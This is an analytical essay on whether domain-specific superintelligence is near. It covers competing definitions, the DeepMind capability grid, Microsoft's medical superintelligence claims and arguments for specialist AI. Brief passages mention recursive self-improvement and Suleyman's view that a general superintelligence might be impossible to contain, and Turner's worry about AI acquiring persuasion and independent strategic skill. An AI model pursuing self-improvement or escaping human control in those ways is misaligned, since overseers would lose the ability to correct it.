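# Domain-specific superintelligence: whether it is near, and what the narrower definition leaves unsolved

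## What superintelligence means, and what changes when it is limited to one domain

Superintelligence, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions of AGI differ widely.

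Since 2025, another use of the word has spread among some companies and researchers, who apply it to systems that surpass people in one field, such as medicine or mathematics, without claiming anything about other fields. Microsoft's "medical superintelligence" is an example. Such a system is more fully called a domain-specific superintelligence. A claim to superintelligence without that qualifier covers nearly everything, so any broad area where people still do better counts against it. A domain-specific claim covers only the tasks inside its domain boundary, which is drawn by whoever makes the claim. That person usually also picks the comparator, the people the system has to surpass: a typical practitioner, the best expert, a team or a whole field. Depending on these choices, the first domain-specific superintelligence was either built decades ago or has yet to be built.

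### The definitions, from Good to Sotos

The statistician I. J. Good introduced a precursor of the modern term in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this standard, a machine must outperform the cleverest person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin.

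The argument that made Good's paper famous depends on the word "all". Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If a machine surpasses people in only one domain, the argument fails at its first step unless that domain is machine design or something close to it. A system that reads scans better than every radiologist, for example, gives no reason to expect that it can design anything.

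Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows a few gaps, where Good allowed none. Bostrom left open how the system works and whether it has conscious experience. He has also described superintelligence more loosely, as minds that greatly outperform the best human ones "across many very general cognitive domains", a wording Wilks (2019) quotes in a critical discussion of his warnings. Wilks explains that the definition has to require many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess, and would otherwise qualify.

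Bostrom wrote that the chess program Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence, because it is smart only within chess. But he added that certain domain-specific superintelligences could be important, such as an "engineering superintelligence" that vastly outperforms the best human minds in engineering. His rule was to state the restriction every time and to use "superintelligence" alone only for the general case. The narrower concept is therefore at least as old as his book, which made the broader one popular. Bostrom also did not consider all domains equal. He thought that a system below human level in most respects, but with a talent for coding and AI research, might improve itself until it became a superintelligence in the full sense.

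John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, proposed the word "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains (*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, 2021). A pocket calculator qualifies, and so does a program that predicts how proteins fold. Sotos illustrated the difference between a savant and a superintelligence with two radar charts of 20 domains each, on which a grey circle marks human performance. The savant's line extends outside the circle in two domains, while the superintelligence's line does so in all but three. In a footnote, he rejected the name "narrow superintelligence", which he considered wordier and a corruption of the definition he took from Bostrom and Good. His paper argues that malicious people with savant software for biology are a nearer danger than any superintelligence.

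### The Levels of AGI grid

Google DeepMind researchers tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a grid. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on performance, which is how well it does compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks over which it reaches that level. Their grid looks like this, with some of the examples left out:

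| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | (none) | calculator software, compilers | people doing piecework through an online platform |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks | not yet achieved |
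| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of people | AlphaFold (protein structure), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

The table's ratings of language models date from September 2023 and have aged, but its layout is still useful. The cell for what others call domain-specific superintelligence is labelled "Superhuman Narrow AI", and the word "superintelligence" appears only in the general column. A later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also reserves ASI for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. It explicitly excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each surpasses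 people in a single domain.

The DeepMind grid's two columns, narrow and general, are too few for a field like medicine. The grid defines narrow systems as having a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general ones as handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A doctor reads scans, questions patients, weighs treatments and notices when a case makes no sense, which is far more than one scoped task but far less than the range expected of a general system. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the two for diverse and complex sets of tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) goes further, proposing five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the DeepMind grid for treating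 generality as a binary property. This criticism matters for domain-specific claims because a "domain" can be anything from predicting one kind of molecule to practising a whole profession, and the grid puts both in the same column.

### The 2025 argument over the word

In late 2025 the looser usage set off an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people who work on AI risk discuss it. In the opening post, the author noted that people had begun to use "superintelligence" for systems that are very good at some coding tasks but still fail to generalise or stay focused. The author did not want to fight this usage, and proposed that anyone with a specific concept to protect should give it a name too clunky for casual conversation, such as "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that can strategically outthink humanity as a whole.

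One commenter asked why anyone should give up the word "superintelligence" so quickly, citing Bostrom's definition and saying that the weaker usage was very recent. They also asked whether Deep Blue or a calculator now counted as a superintelligence. Another welcomed finer vocabulary as an aid to thinking but objected to giving up a word just to stay ahead of hype on social media. Someone replied that if most researchers end up studying systems that are superhuman in some weak sense, anyone who insists that the word means the overwhelming kind will spend many conversations correcting people. Another commenter agreed that the old meaning was historically correct but supported using the new term. They said that "super" evokes Superman, who is in a different category from the strongest human, but strictly means only "better", and that marketers can exploit this ambiguity.

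Both camps had a point, but "overwhelming" describes how far ahead a system is and perhaps, as another commenter objected, how well the world can defend itself. Single-domain claims raise a different problem, which is how many domains the system is ahead in. A chess engine overwhelms every human chess player but threatens no one's job outside chess. Bostrom's rule of naming the restriction, which takes one adjective, deals with breadth more directly.

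### What a claim has to settle

Anyone who calls a system superintelligent in a domain has made at least six choices, stated or not: which tasks count, who or what the system is compared with, how much better it must perform, how reliably it must do so, what resources each side may use, and whether the comparison takes place in a test or in real conditions.

Medicine, unlike chess, has no agreed set of tasks, so a claim of superintelligence in medicine could cover only written case histories or also include examining a frightened patient. AGI has the same problem. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks it requires and decline to fix the share that a system must pass, which they expect to be very high but probably below 100%.

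The choice of comparator can move the bar even more. In the DeepMind grid, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. In a profession, this group is harder to define, since the "skilled adults" might be general practitioners or the specialists to whom they refer patients. Genewein and colleagues set an extreme bar, requiring ASI to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do it at least ten times faster. The lower levels are loosely defined. AlphaGo is rated at the 99th percentile in the 2023 grid but superhuman in the 2026 report, even though Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

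For some tasks, there is almost no human performance to compare a system with. Morris and colleagues say that a system with abilities people lack entirely outperforms everyone by definition. That is true, but it makes superintelligence easy to claim for tasks no person has ever been able to do.

Good and Bostrom both require a large margin: the machine must "far surpass" people for Good and "greatly" exceed them for Bostrom. The top row of the grid requires only that a system beat everybody, by any margin. A large margin is impossible on many tests. If the best specialists already answer 95% of the questions correctly, no system can lead them by more than five percentage points, and its supporters will have to base their case on its lower error rate, or on speed and cost.

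Reliability concerns whether the system must outperform people on average or in every kind of case. Resources matter because people use tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human competitors may use them and suggest that it depends on the task. For example, a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Genewein and colleagues limit people to 2010 technology because, without a cut-off, people could in theory match any superintelligence by first building one themselves.

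Morris and colleagues hold that showing an ability should be enough, without deploying the system. They concede that performance in practice can differ from the ability shown. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it too hard to write prompts that produce its best work.

Whether a calculator counts as superintelligent in its domain depends on the choice of tasks, comparator and resources. If the tasks are sums that fit on its display and the comparator is anyone with pencil and paper, no person comes near it for speed or accuracy. If the tasks include all of mathematics, it fails because it can't write proofs. If the tasks are still sums but the person also has a calculator, the margin disappears. Sotos accepts the calculator as a savant, while Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0, which is for things that are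 not AI. Its performance cannot be the reason, since nobody beats it at arithmetic. The reason must be how it works, although their paper's first principle is to judge capabilities rather than processes. It is reasonable to leave calculators off a scale of AI progress, but anyone who feels that a calculator obviously doesn't count is relying on something other than its performance in its domain.

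Whether a chess engine counts as superintelligent depends on how reliable it has to be. A forum post entitled *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. The human record is 2882. Under the standard formula, a player with that lead would score about 99 points in 100 games, so Stockfish qualifies if the test is winning games against an unaided champion. But the post also shows a "fortress", a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A person who knows the rules can see that it is a draw, while Stockfish rates it as a win until its search gets close enough to the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. Stockfish is therefore not superintelligent at chess if that means judging every position better than every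 person.

A commenter on the post explained why the flaw had lasted. The developers test each change to the program in games it plays against itself, fortresses are rare, and code to detect them had not added enough strength to justify the complexity. The developers therefore chose what to fix by its effect on the average score. The post's author concluded that a system can crush people without being better at everything. That is fair, but it also means that crushing people in most games is weak evidence of how well the system handles unusual positions.

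### An average can hide the rare cases

The same thing can happen in any domain where cases differ in how common they are. Suppose that 80% of the cases in some field are common and 20% are rare. A system gets 95% of the common ones right and 30% of the rare ones. An expert gets 75% right throughout. The system's average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82%, so it beats the expert by seven points. Over 1,000 cases the result looks like this:

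| | Common cases (800) | Rare cases (200) | All cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, correct | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Expert, correct | 600 | 150 | 750 |

The headline claim that the system "outperforms experts" is true here, but on rare cases the expert is right two and a half times as often, and 140 of the system's 180 errors occur in one fifth of the cases.

Whether the system counts as better depends on the mix of cases and the harm each error does, neither of which the average shows. The two scores are equal when rare cases make up about 31% of the total. At a referral centre where half the cases are rare, the system scores 62.5% and the expert still scores 75%. With the original mix, the system makes 40 errors on common cases and 140 on rare ones, while the expert makes 200 and 50. If an error on a rare case does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error on a common case, the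 expert does less harm overall, despite making 70 more errors.

Redrawing the domain to include only the common cases would also remove the problem on paper. The system then leads by 95 to 75, and the rare cases belong to some other domain. This is legitimate if somebody can tell in advance whether a case is common or rare. Sending common cases to the system and rare ones to the expert would get 910 of the 1,000 right, better than either alone. But recognizing a rare case is often the hard part of an expert's job, and a test made up only of common cases does not measure that skill.

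### Narrow in training, in ability or in permitted use

People who call an AI system "narrow" may mean that its developers trained it mainly for one domain, that it can do only one kind of thing, or that its owner allows it to do only one kind of thing. A system that is narrow in the first sense is a specialist model, whereas a general model is trained on broad data to work in many domains. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines the first two senses, defining narrow AI as AI that is trained for a specific task or family of tasks and lacks general intelligence and the ability to transfer what it has learned. The first two senses do coincide in a chess engine such as Stockfish, which can't write a letter whatever its settings.

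Narrow training does not guarantee narrow ability. A company can take a general model, train it further on medical records and sell it as a medical specialist, and the model may still write code and answer questions about tax law. A general model can also surpass people in one domain and be mediocre elsewhere. This case counts as narrow in the DeepMind grid, whose Competent Narrow cell includes the best language models of 2023 for short essays and simple coding only, although those models were as general as any at the time. Sotos's definition of a savant is similarly loose. It requires a savant to greatly exceed people in only one or a few domains, but sets no limit on its ability in the others. A system with superhuman ability at designing proteins and ordinary human ability at everything else would therefore be a savant, and by most definitions also an AGI.

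Narrowness in permitted use differs from the other kinds because it depends on the arrangements around a model. A hospital may run a general model behind an interface that answers only clinical questions, with filters and a contract to enforce that limit. To the doctors who use it, it looks like a specialist model. Without the filters, the same model will draft a contract or write malicious software if it could do so before they were added.

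## The case that superintelligence in single domains is close

Much of the case that domain-specific superintelligence is close comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. In November 2025 he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft and published an essay on what the team would build, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. By "humanist superintelligence" he means very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He expects such systems to "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on how much they can do on their own.

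Suleyman bases this position on the dangers of general superintelligence. He writes that a system that far outperformed people at everything would probably keep improving itself, so people would have to contain and align it for ever, in every company, start-up and government. He has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring account of how to do this. He therefore proposes a series of domain-specific superintelligences, each built to address a particular social problem, instead of a system that beats all humans at all tasks. He thinks this route offers almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. But he told Semafor that developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

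His later statements fit this position less well. In June 2026 he told the technology podcast Decoder that superintelligence was "just around the corner", without specifying a domain (*Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*). When asked to define it, he said there was a lot of fluidity around these phrases. He also described building computing clusters big enough to train frontier models. Microsoft's stated goal may be domain-specific, but the company is also training general models.

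### The dates for medicine

Medicine has the nearest predicted date. In the essay, Suleyman predicts medical superintelligence "in the next few years" and describes it as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnostics, plus strong planning and prediction in working clinics. As evidence, he cites MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that outscored physicians on difficult published cases. A SemiWiki forum post about the launch gives his forecast as two to three years, which would mean between late 2027 and late 2028.

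He gave more detail in October 2026, when the journal *Science* published the study of MAI-DxO. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, he expects that in 2027 AI for medical records will be close to the kind of breakthrough it has already had in coding, with very accurate predictions of how a patient's case may develop. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, plan to release a healthcare model that year. Inc. Russia reports that he also expects health models to improve by an order of magnitude within 24 to 36 months.

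That last forecast is unclear about what would improve. For a system that is already right 85% of the time, it could mean cutting the error rate from 15% to 1.5%, which would be a medical breakthrough, or cutting the running cost to a tenth, which would make the present level of skill cheaper.

Suleyman also spoke to The Verge that month. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* quotes him in Polish as saying that within the next few years Microsoft will build something that nobody can tell apart from human ability. The forecast was also "a few years" in November 2025, eleven months earlier. Because the phrase is so vague, repeating it doesn't show that the date has slipped, and it will be hard to say when the forecast has failed. The two-to-three-year version is easier to check because it runs out at the end of 2028.

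### Turner on mathematics

Some people already describe AI as superintelligent in mathematics. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference in India in October 2026 that AI models "are already in many ways superintelligent" in the field. According to NDTV, he based this on recent work at OpenAI, whose internal models had tackled problems open for decades and solved several of them after a few hours.

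The standard of comparison is much higher in mathematics than in medicine. A model that solves a problem open for decades has done something that everyone who tried had failed to do. But "in many ways" is an important qualification. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that other people can use, and solving open problems is little evidence of either ability.

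Turner added his own caveat that AI capabilities are "spiky". A system can be extraordinary in one area and limited in another, he said, and today's models still fall short in aspects of common sense. If abilities are uneven and all rising, some will pass human level before others. Some domain-specific superintelligence would then almost certainly come before the general kind, and the main disagreement is over how much earlier.

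Turner seems to expect a short wait for general superintelligence, which he said could be only a year to 18 months away. He cares most about whether AI systems acquire the combination of skills needed to act strategically and independently, above all persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. He thinks people will improve these skills by giving AI systems jobs such as running a company. Suleyman presents superintelligence in single domains as a goal, whereas Turner treats mathematics as an early sign of what is coming in other domains.

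### The argument in premises

Neither man sets out his reasoning formally, but the case for single domains can be put like this:

1. AI improves fastest where it has plenty of data to learn from and plenty of feedback on its results.
2. Some domains have both.
3. Large benefits can come from these domains without a general system.
4. So superintelligence will arrive in these domains first, and developers have good reason to build it there.

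Turner's remarks bear only on the first two premises. The third is Suleyman's.

In the Decoder interview, Suleyman supported the first premise with the record of the past 15 years. He said developers had increased the computation they put into essentially the same general-purpose design a trillion-fold, and that it had worked for sound, images, text and code. He described the gains as "log-linear", meaning each tenfold increase in computation brings a roughly equal gain in test scores. He said progress would compound if models discovered new knowledge or improved themselves, but he expects very large gains from computation alone.

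A made-up example shows how this could lead to a forecast of a few years. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test and gains ten points with each tenfold increase in computation. To reach 90%, it needs three such increases, or a thousand times as much computation. At a rate of twelve tenfold increases in 15 years, or one every 15 months, that would take just under four years. The forecast holds only if developers can keep increasing computation at that rate and the test still measures what matters in the domain at high scores.

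More computation helps in every domain, however, so the order in which domains reach superintelligence has to depend on data and feedback. Here Suleyman relies on a cycle he calls a flywheel, in which a company releases a model, finds out where it fails in real use, fixes the faults and starts again. He says this worked first for chat and then for code, and that from 2027 it will work for medical records and software that supports doctors' decisions.

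His interviewer, whose background is in law, doubted that the lesson from code carries over, because code either runs or fails, while nothing checks a legal argument as quickly or easily. Suleyman replied that running is only part of what makes code good. It also has to be easy to extend and be the app somebody wanted, which takes judgement. He added that chat has no such check at all, yet chatbots had reached roughly human level through contact with real users.

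The interviewer then asked how Suleyman measured human-level performance in chat. He said that his AI assistant writes him a better daily briefing than his chief of staff can, and that many millions of people turn to chatbots for advice, coaching and emotional support. Popularity is weak evidence of quality, since people also use chatbots because they are cheap and always available, and someone who gets bad advice may never find out. Suleyman is probably right that a model can improve a great deal without a strict checker. But anyone claiming superintelligence also needs a way to tell that the model has surpassed the best people, and its popularity doesn't show this.

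The second premise looks sound for some parts of medicine and doubtful for others. Data is easier to get than fast feedback. The Mayo Clinic is contributing de-identified clinical records, including records that follow patients over time, and plans to test and refine the new model in its own clinics. The speed of feedback varies far more, since a biopsy can settle a diagnosis within days but it can take years to learn whether a treatment was the right one.

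Drug development is slower still. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* contrasts AI executives' predictions that most major diseases will be gone within about a decade with the view of drug developers. A new drug takes 10 to 12 years, and most of that time is spent on biological testing, clinical trials and regulatory review, which a faster search for molecules does not shorten. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, said his company had tried about 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds and none had produced a working drug on its own. By the first premise, then, AI should surpass people at reading medical records well before it surpasses them at finding cures, so "medicine" is too broad a category for a single forecast.

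Suleyman's dates follow this pattern. He expects results from medical records in 2027, but in energy, where a new power plant design can take years to build and test, he predicts cheap and abundant renewable power only "before 2040".

The third premise differs from the others because it concerns motive. If single domains can deliver large benefits, companies have a reason to work on them, but that doesn't make the work any easier. The premise also depends on what counts as a domain. Suleyman's essay lists three "application domains": medicine, clean energy, and an AI companion for everyone. The companion would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, and would adapt to the strengths and weaknesses of every student. To do that well for everyone, it would have to explain calculus, sort out a tax deadline and comfort a person whose father has just died. That range is hardly a single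 domain, and the DeepMind grid would place such a system in the general column. If the companion is to supply a large share of the benefits, those benefits need a general system.

A more charitable reading is that Suleyman was listing uses for AI, without claiming that each would have its own narrow system. "Domain specific" would then refer to permitted use rather than ability.

Even if all three premises hold, they establish only the order of events, not when they will happen. They also leave open whether progress will slow once models match the best people. That may depend on where the feedback comes from. Feedback from real outcomes can correct a model even where every expert is wrong. If the feedback is instead doctors' opinions of the model's answers, it's harder to see how the model would outperform the best doctors, although it might learn more from thousands of them than any one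 of them knows.

### Parity or superiority

Suleyman and Microsoft have set very different standards for medical superintelligence. When the company announced MAI-DxO in June 2025, Suleyman described the term in an interview carried by Antera News' *Microsoft's AI Health Research Nears 'Medical Superintelligence' Breakthrough* (2025). He said it would be a model "multiple times better than the best humans in the world", with the breadth of most expert clinicians and the depth of any one of them. That clearly meets the usual definition of superintelligence, but the essay published five months later requires only expert-level performance. Microsoft's October 2026 statement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), defines the goal, according to Punto Informatico, as surpassing the best health systems led by people, both in medical reasoning and in coordinating a patient's care from start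 to finish.

| Date | What the system should achieve | Level |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | several times better than the best people, with the breadth of most experts | far above any individual |
| November 2025 | expert-level performance across all diagnostics | parity with experts |
| June 2026 | "parity with human performance" on many more tasks, in medicine and elsewhere | parity |
| October 2026, to The Verge | something nobody can tell apart from human ability | parity |
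| October 2026, company statement | better than the best human-led health systems | above whole institutions |

The statements tied most closely to a forecast describe parity. By the standard of Suleyman's own essay, parity falls short of superintelligence, which has to go far beyond human performance. The remark to The Verge comes from a translated Polish report, so it calls for some caution, but another Polish report, Tabletowo's *Czy AI zastąpi lekarzy?*, renders it almost identically.

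An article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), points out that the superintelligence Suleyman describes amounts to human-level performance on professional tasks, many of which are routine computer work such as writing documents and filling in spreadsheets. Fortune (2025), reporting the launch of his team, judged the industry's new use of "superintelligence" to be better marketing than science for now.

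### How expert level could still exceed any one expert

Microsoft replies persuasively that an AI matching experts across a whole profession already surpasses each of them. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced the company's MAI-DxO system. heise online's *On the way to medical superintelligence* summarises the argument that a doctor's expertise is usually either broad or deep, so no single doctor could cover the full range of cases in the test, while AI can have both breadth and depth.

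Suppose, for illustration, that medicine has 20 specialties with equal numbers of cases, and that each specialist correctly diagnoses 80% of cases in their own field and 50% in the other 19. Each specialist's average across all fields is then 51.5%. A system that diagnoses 80% of cases correctly in every field would not beat any specialist in their own field, but its overall accuracy would be 28.5 percentage points higher than any individual doctor's.

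A hospital that sends every patient to the right specialist also gets 80% right, so the AI system has no lead over it. If the hospital sends one patient in ten to the wrong specialist, it gets 77% right and the AI system leads by three points. Breadth therefore gives an AI system a huge advantage over a single doctor but very little over a well-run team. Microsoft's own definition of October 2026 compares AI with the best health systems. An AI system with only expert-level skill would have to meet that definition mainly by coordinating care better, which a diagnostic test taken by single doctors can't show.

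Reliability could also turn parity with experts into an advantage. Doctors get tired, so a system that always performed as well as a doctor does on a good day would beat that doctor over a year. Albergotti suspects that Microsoft's business customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would rather have average intelligence with superhuman reliability. He doesn't think this will be easy to provide, because he thinks the unpredictability of current models is part of what makes them powerful.

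The last part of the reply is that cheap expert skill, available everywhere, could do more for patients who live a day's journey from the nearest specialist than a system slightly better than the best cardiologist in Boston. For these patients, the realistic alternative to the system may be no expert at all. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health work, told reporters in October 2026 that the biggest problem in healthcare is the widening gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply.

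This is a strong argument for building the technology, but it is about how many people the skill reaches, not the level of skill that would make a system superintelligent. Reach also depends on where hospitals and companies deploy the system. In *Our values in operation*, Microsoft AI describes its project with the Mayo Clinic as a way to bring expert medical intelligence to millions more people who need it, but the model will go first to the Mayo Clinic, which already has plenty of expertise.

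## The case for building specialists instead of one general system

Suleyman wants AI limited to single domains mainly because he thinks a general superintelligence would be too dangerous. Two groups of researchers favour specialists because they expect them to work better. One group, which includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning at New York University, argues from theory that no system can be good at everything. The other, which works with the engineer Niraj Jha at Princeton University, has trained a medical model by a method meant for any field with well-organised knowledge. It hopes to link many such models together.

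### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the usual definition of AGI as AI that matches people's general intelligence, because they don't think people's intelligence is general. In their view, evolution fitted people for the limited range of tasks that mattered to survival, and this range feels complete because people can't see their own blind spots. They point to Moravec's paradox: walking feels easy to people but is much harder for computers than chess, which feels hard to people. By their standard, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only for a human, since it isn't very difficult to write a program that beats him.

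Carlsen's losses to chess computers show that people hit a low ceiling in one domain, which in the DeepMind grid's terms is a limit on performance, not generality. He could still learn a new card game this afternoon, which Stockfish could not do. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people are excellent at learning new skills, but they object to calling this ability general when it covers only the kinds of task that people evolved to handle.

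Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected this view in December 2025, when he wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence, a term from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, means the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, much as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can carry out any computation.

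Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Suppose the task is to sort black-and-white pictures into two piles. There are 2^n different pictures with n pixels, so there are 2^(2^n) possible sorting rules. With only ten pixels, there are about 1.8 × 10^308 rules. With 60 pixels, writing down a single arbitrary rule would take 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes, far more than anyone could memorise.

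But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, and a computer without enough storage couldn't hold them either. Failing to learn them is weak evidence against people being general in any useful sense. Hassabis's standard, in contrast, is too easy to meet, because a home computer with enough time and memory can also carry out any computation, and it isn't intelligent. People differ from a chess engine in how many useful things they can learn in a reasonable time. Neither a standard that covers all possible problems nor one that assumes unlimited memory measures that.

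### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In its version for search, a problem is a function f that gives a score to every candidate in a finite set. A search method tries candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and can use the scores it has seen to choose the next. Take any two methods a and b, any number of tries m, and any sequence d of m scores. Then

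Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, no search method beats another, and the cleverest method does no better than random guessing.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the left box first finds a prize in four of the eight, and so does someone who starts on the right. Neither person can learn anything about the other two boxes from the first, because every combination is equally common.

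Now suppose whoever fills the boxes always works from left to right. Only four arrangements remain: no prizes, a prize in the first box, prizes in the first two, or prizes in all three. A search that starts on the left finds a prize immediately in three of the four cases, while one that starts on the right does so in only one. Starting on the left is better because the problems share a structure that this method exploits.

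Real problems share structure too. Similar inputs usually have similar outputs, and the same physics applies in a hospital and a power station. If such regularities hold across medicine, law and engineering, a single learning method that exploits them can outperform other methods in all three fields. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. It also gives no reason to prefer specialists, since their average performance over all possible problems is no better than that of any other method.

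The theorem does imply that any advantage has to come from a good fit between a method and the problems it faces. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point, but they also use the theorem to argue that AGI is unachievable if it is defined to cover everything computable. Few definitions are that broad. Morris and colleagues, for example, ask for a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the theorem has no bearing on whether one system could master those. Even Legg and Hutter's formal measure of universal intelligence gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones, whereas the theorem concerns a uniform average.

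### Finite resources and interference

The paper then restates the theorem in terms of energy. If a developer spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so someone who concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This is a separate argument, because the theorem is about the number of tries, not energy. It is also the better argument, since every developer has a budget.

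How much it proves depends on whether learning one task helps with another. Suppose a developer splits a training budget B equally among k tasks. If no task helps any other, each one benefits from B/k, which does shrink towards zero as k grows. But if a fraction s of the effort spent on each task also helps every other task, each one benefits from

B/k + s(k − 1)B/k = B[s + (1 − s)/k].

With s = 0.6 and ten tasks, each task benefits from 0.64B, and adding more tasks never lowers this below 0.6B. A specialist system built with the whole budget B still gets more for its one task. But a developer who spends 2B on a general system gets the equivalent of 1.28B on each of the ten tasks, which is more than ten separate specialists get with a combined budget of 10B.

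The fraction can also be negative, which researchers call negative transfer. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce its errors. If one task pushes a shared parameter up and another pushes it down, each undoes some of the other's progress. With s = −0.05 and ten tasks, each task benefits from only 0.055B, about half its equal share.

Goldfeder and colleagues write that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Theory alone can't establish which effect is larger between particular tasks, such as reading scans and choosing drugs, so their argument needs evidence from those tasks.

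Advocates of specialists cite biology, where a generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal set for any one of them. They also cite planning, which can become intractable in the worst case when a system has to handle arbitrary environments. A specialist can avoid much of this difficulty by handling fewer kinds of environment. But a general system also only needs to handle the environments it is likely to meet.

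Goldfeder and colleagues' main example from AI is AlphaFold, and they credit its success at predicting protein structure to its focus on that one task. They expect an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it specialises internally. Some large models already do this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite as proof that specialisation is necessary. But a customer who uses such a model for both medicine and contracts is still using one general model. If internal specialisation is enough, the argument is about how to build a general system and gives no reason to stop building one.

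An obvious objection to building specialists is the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They say that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The distinction is sound, but whether focus remains useful as models grow is again an empirical question.

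### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills, so it doesn't have to excel at everything from the start.

They chose speed of learning as their measure because they want a goal to be achievable, consistent and possible to assess. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because those definitions apply the word "general" to something that isn't. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which they think is impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. Speed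 of learning seems to avoid that problem.

Comparing systems by how quickly they learn still requires someone to choose which tasks they should learn quickly. Suppose system A learns one task in an hour and another in a year, while system B takes a month for each. The average learning time is about six months for A and one month for B, so B looks faster. But if we use the geometric mean, which compares times by ratio, A's typical time is about four days and A looks much faster. The ranking also depends on which task matters more.

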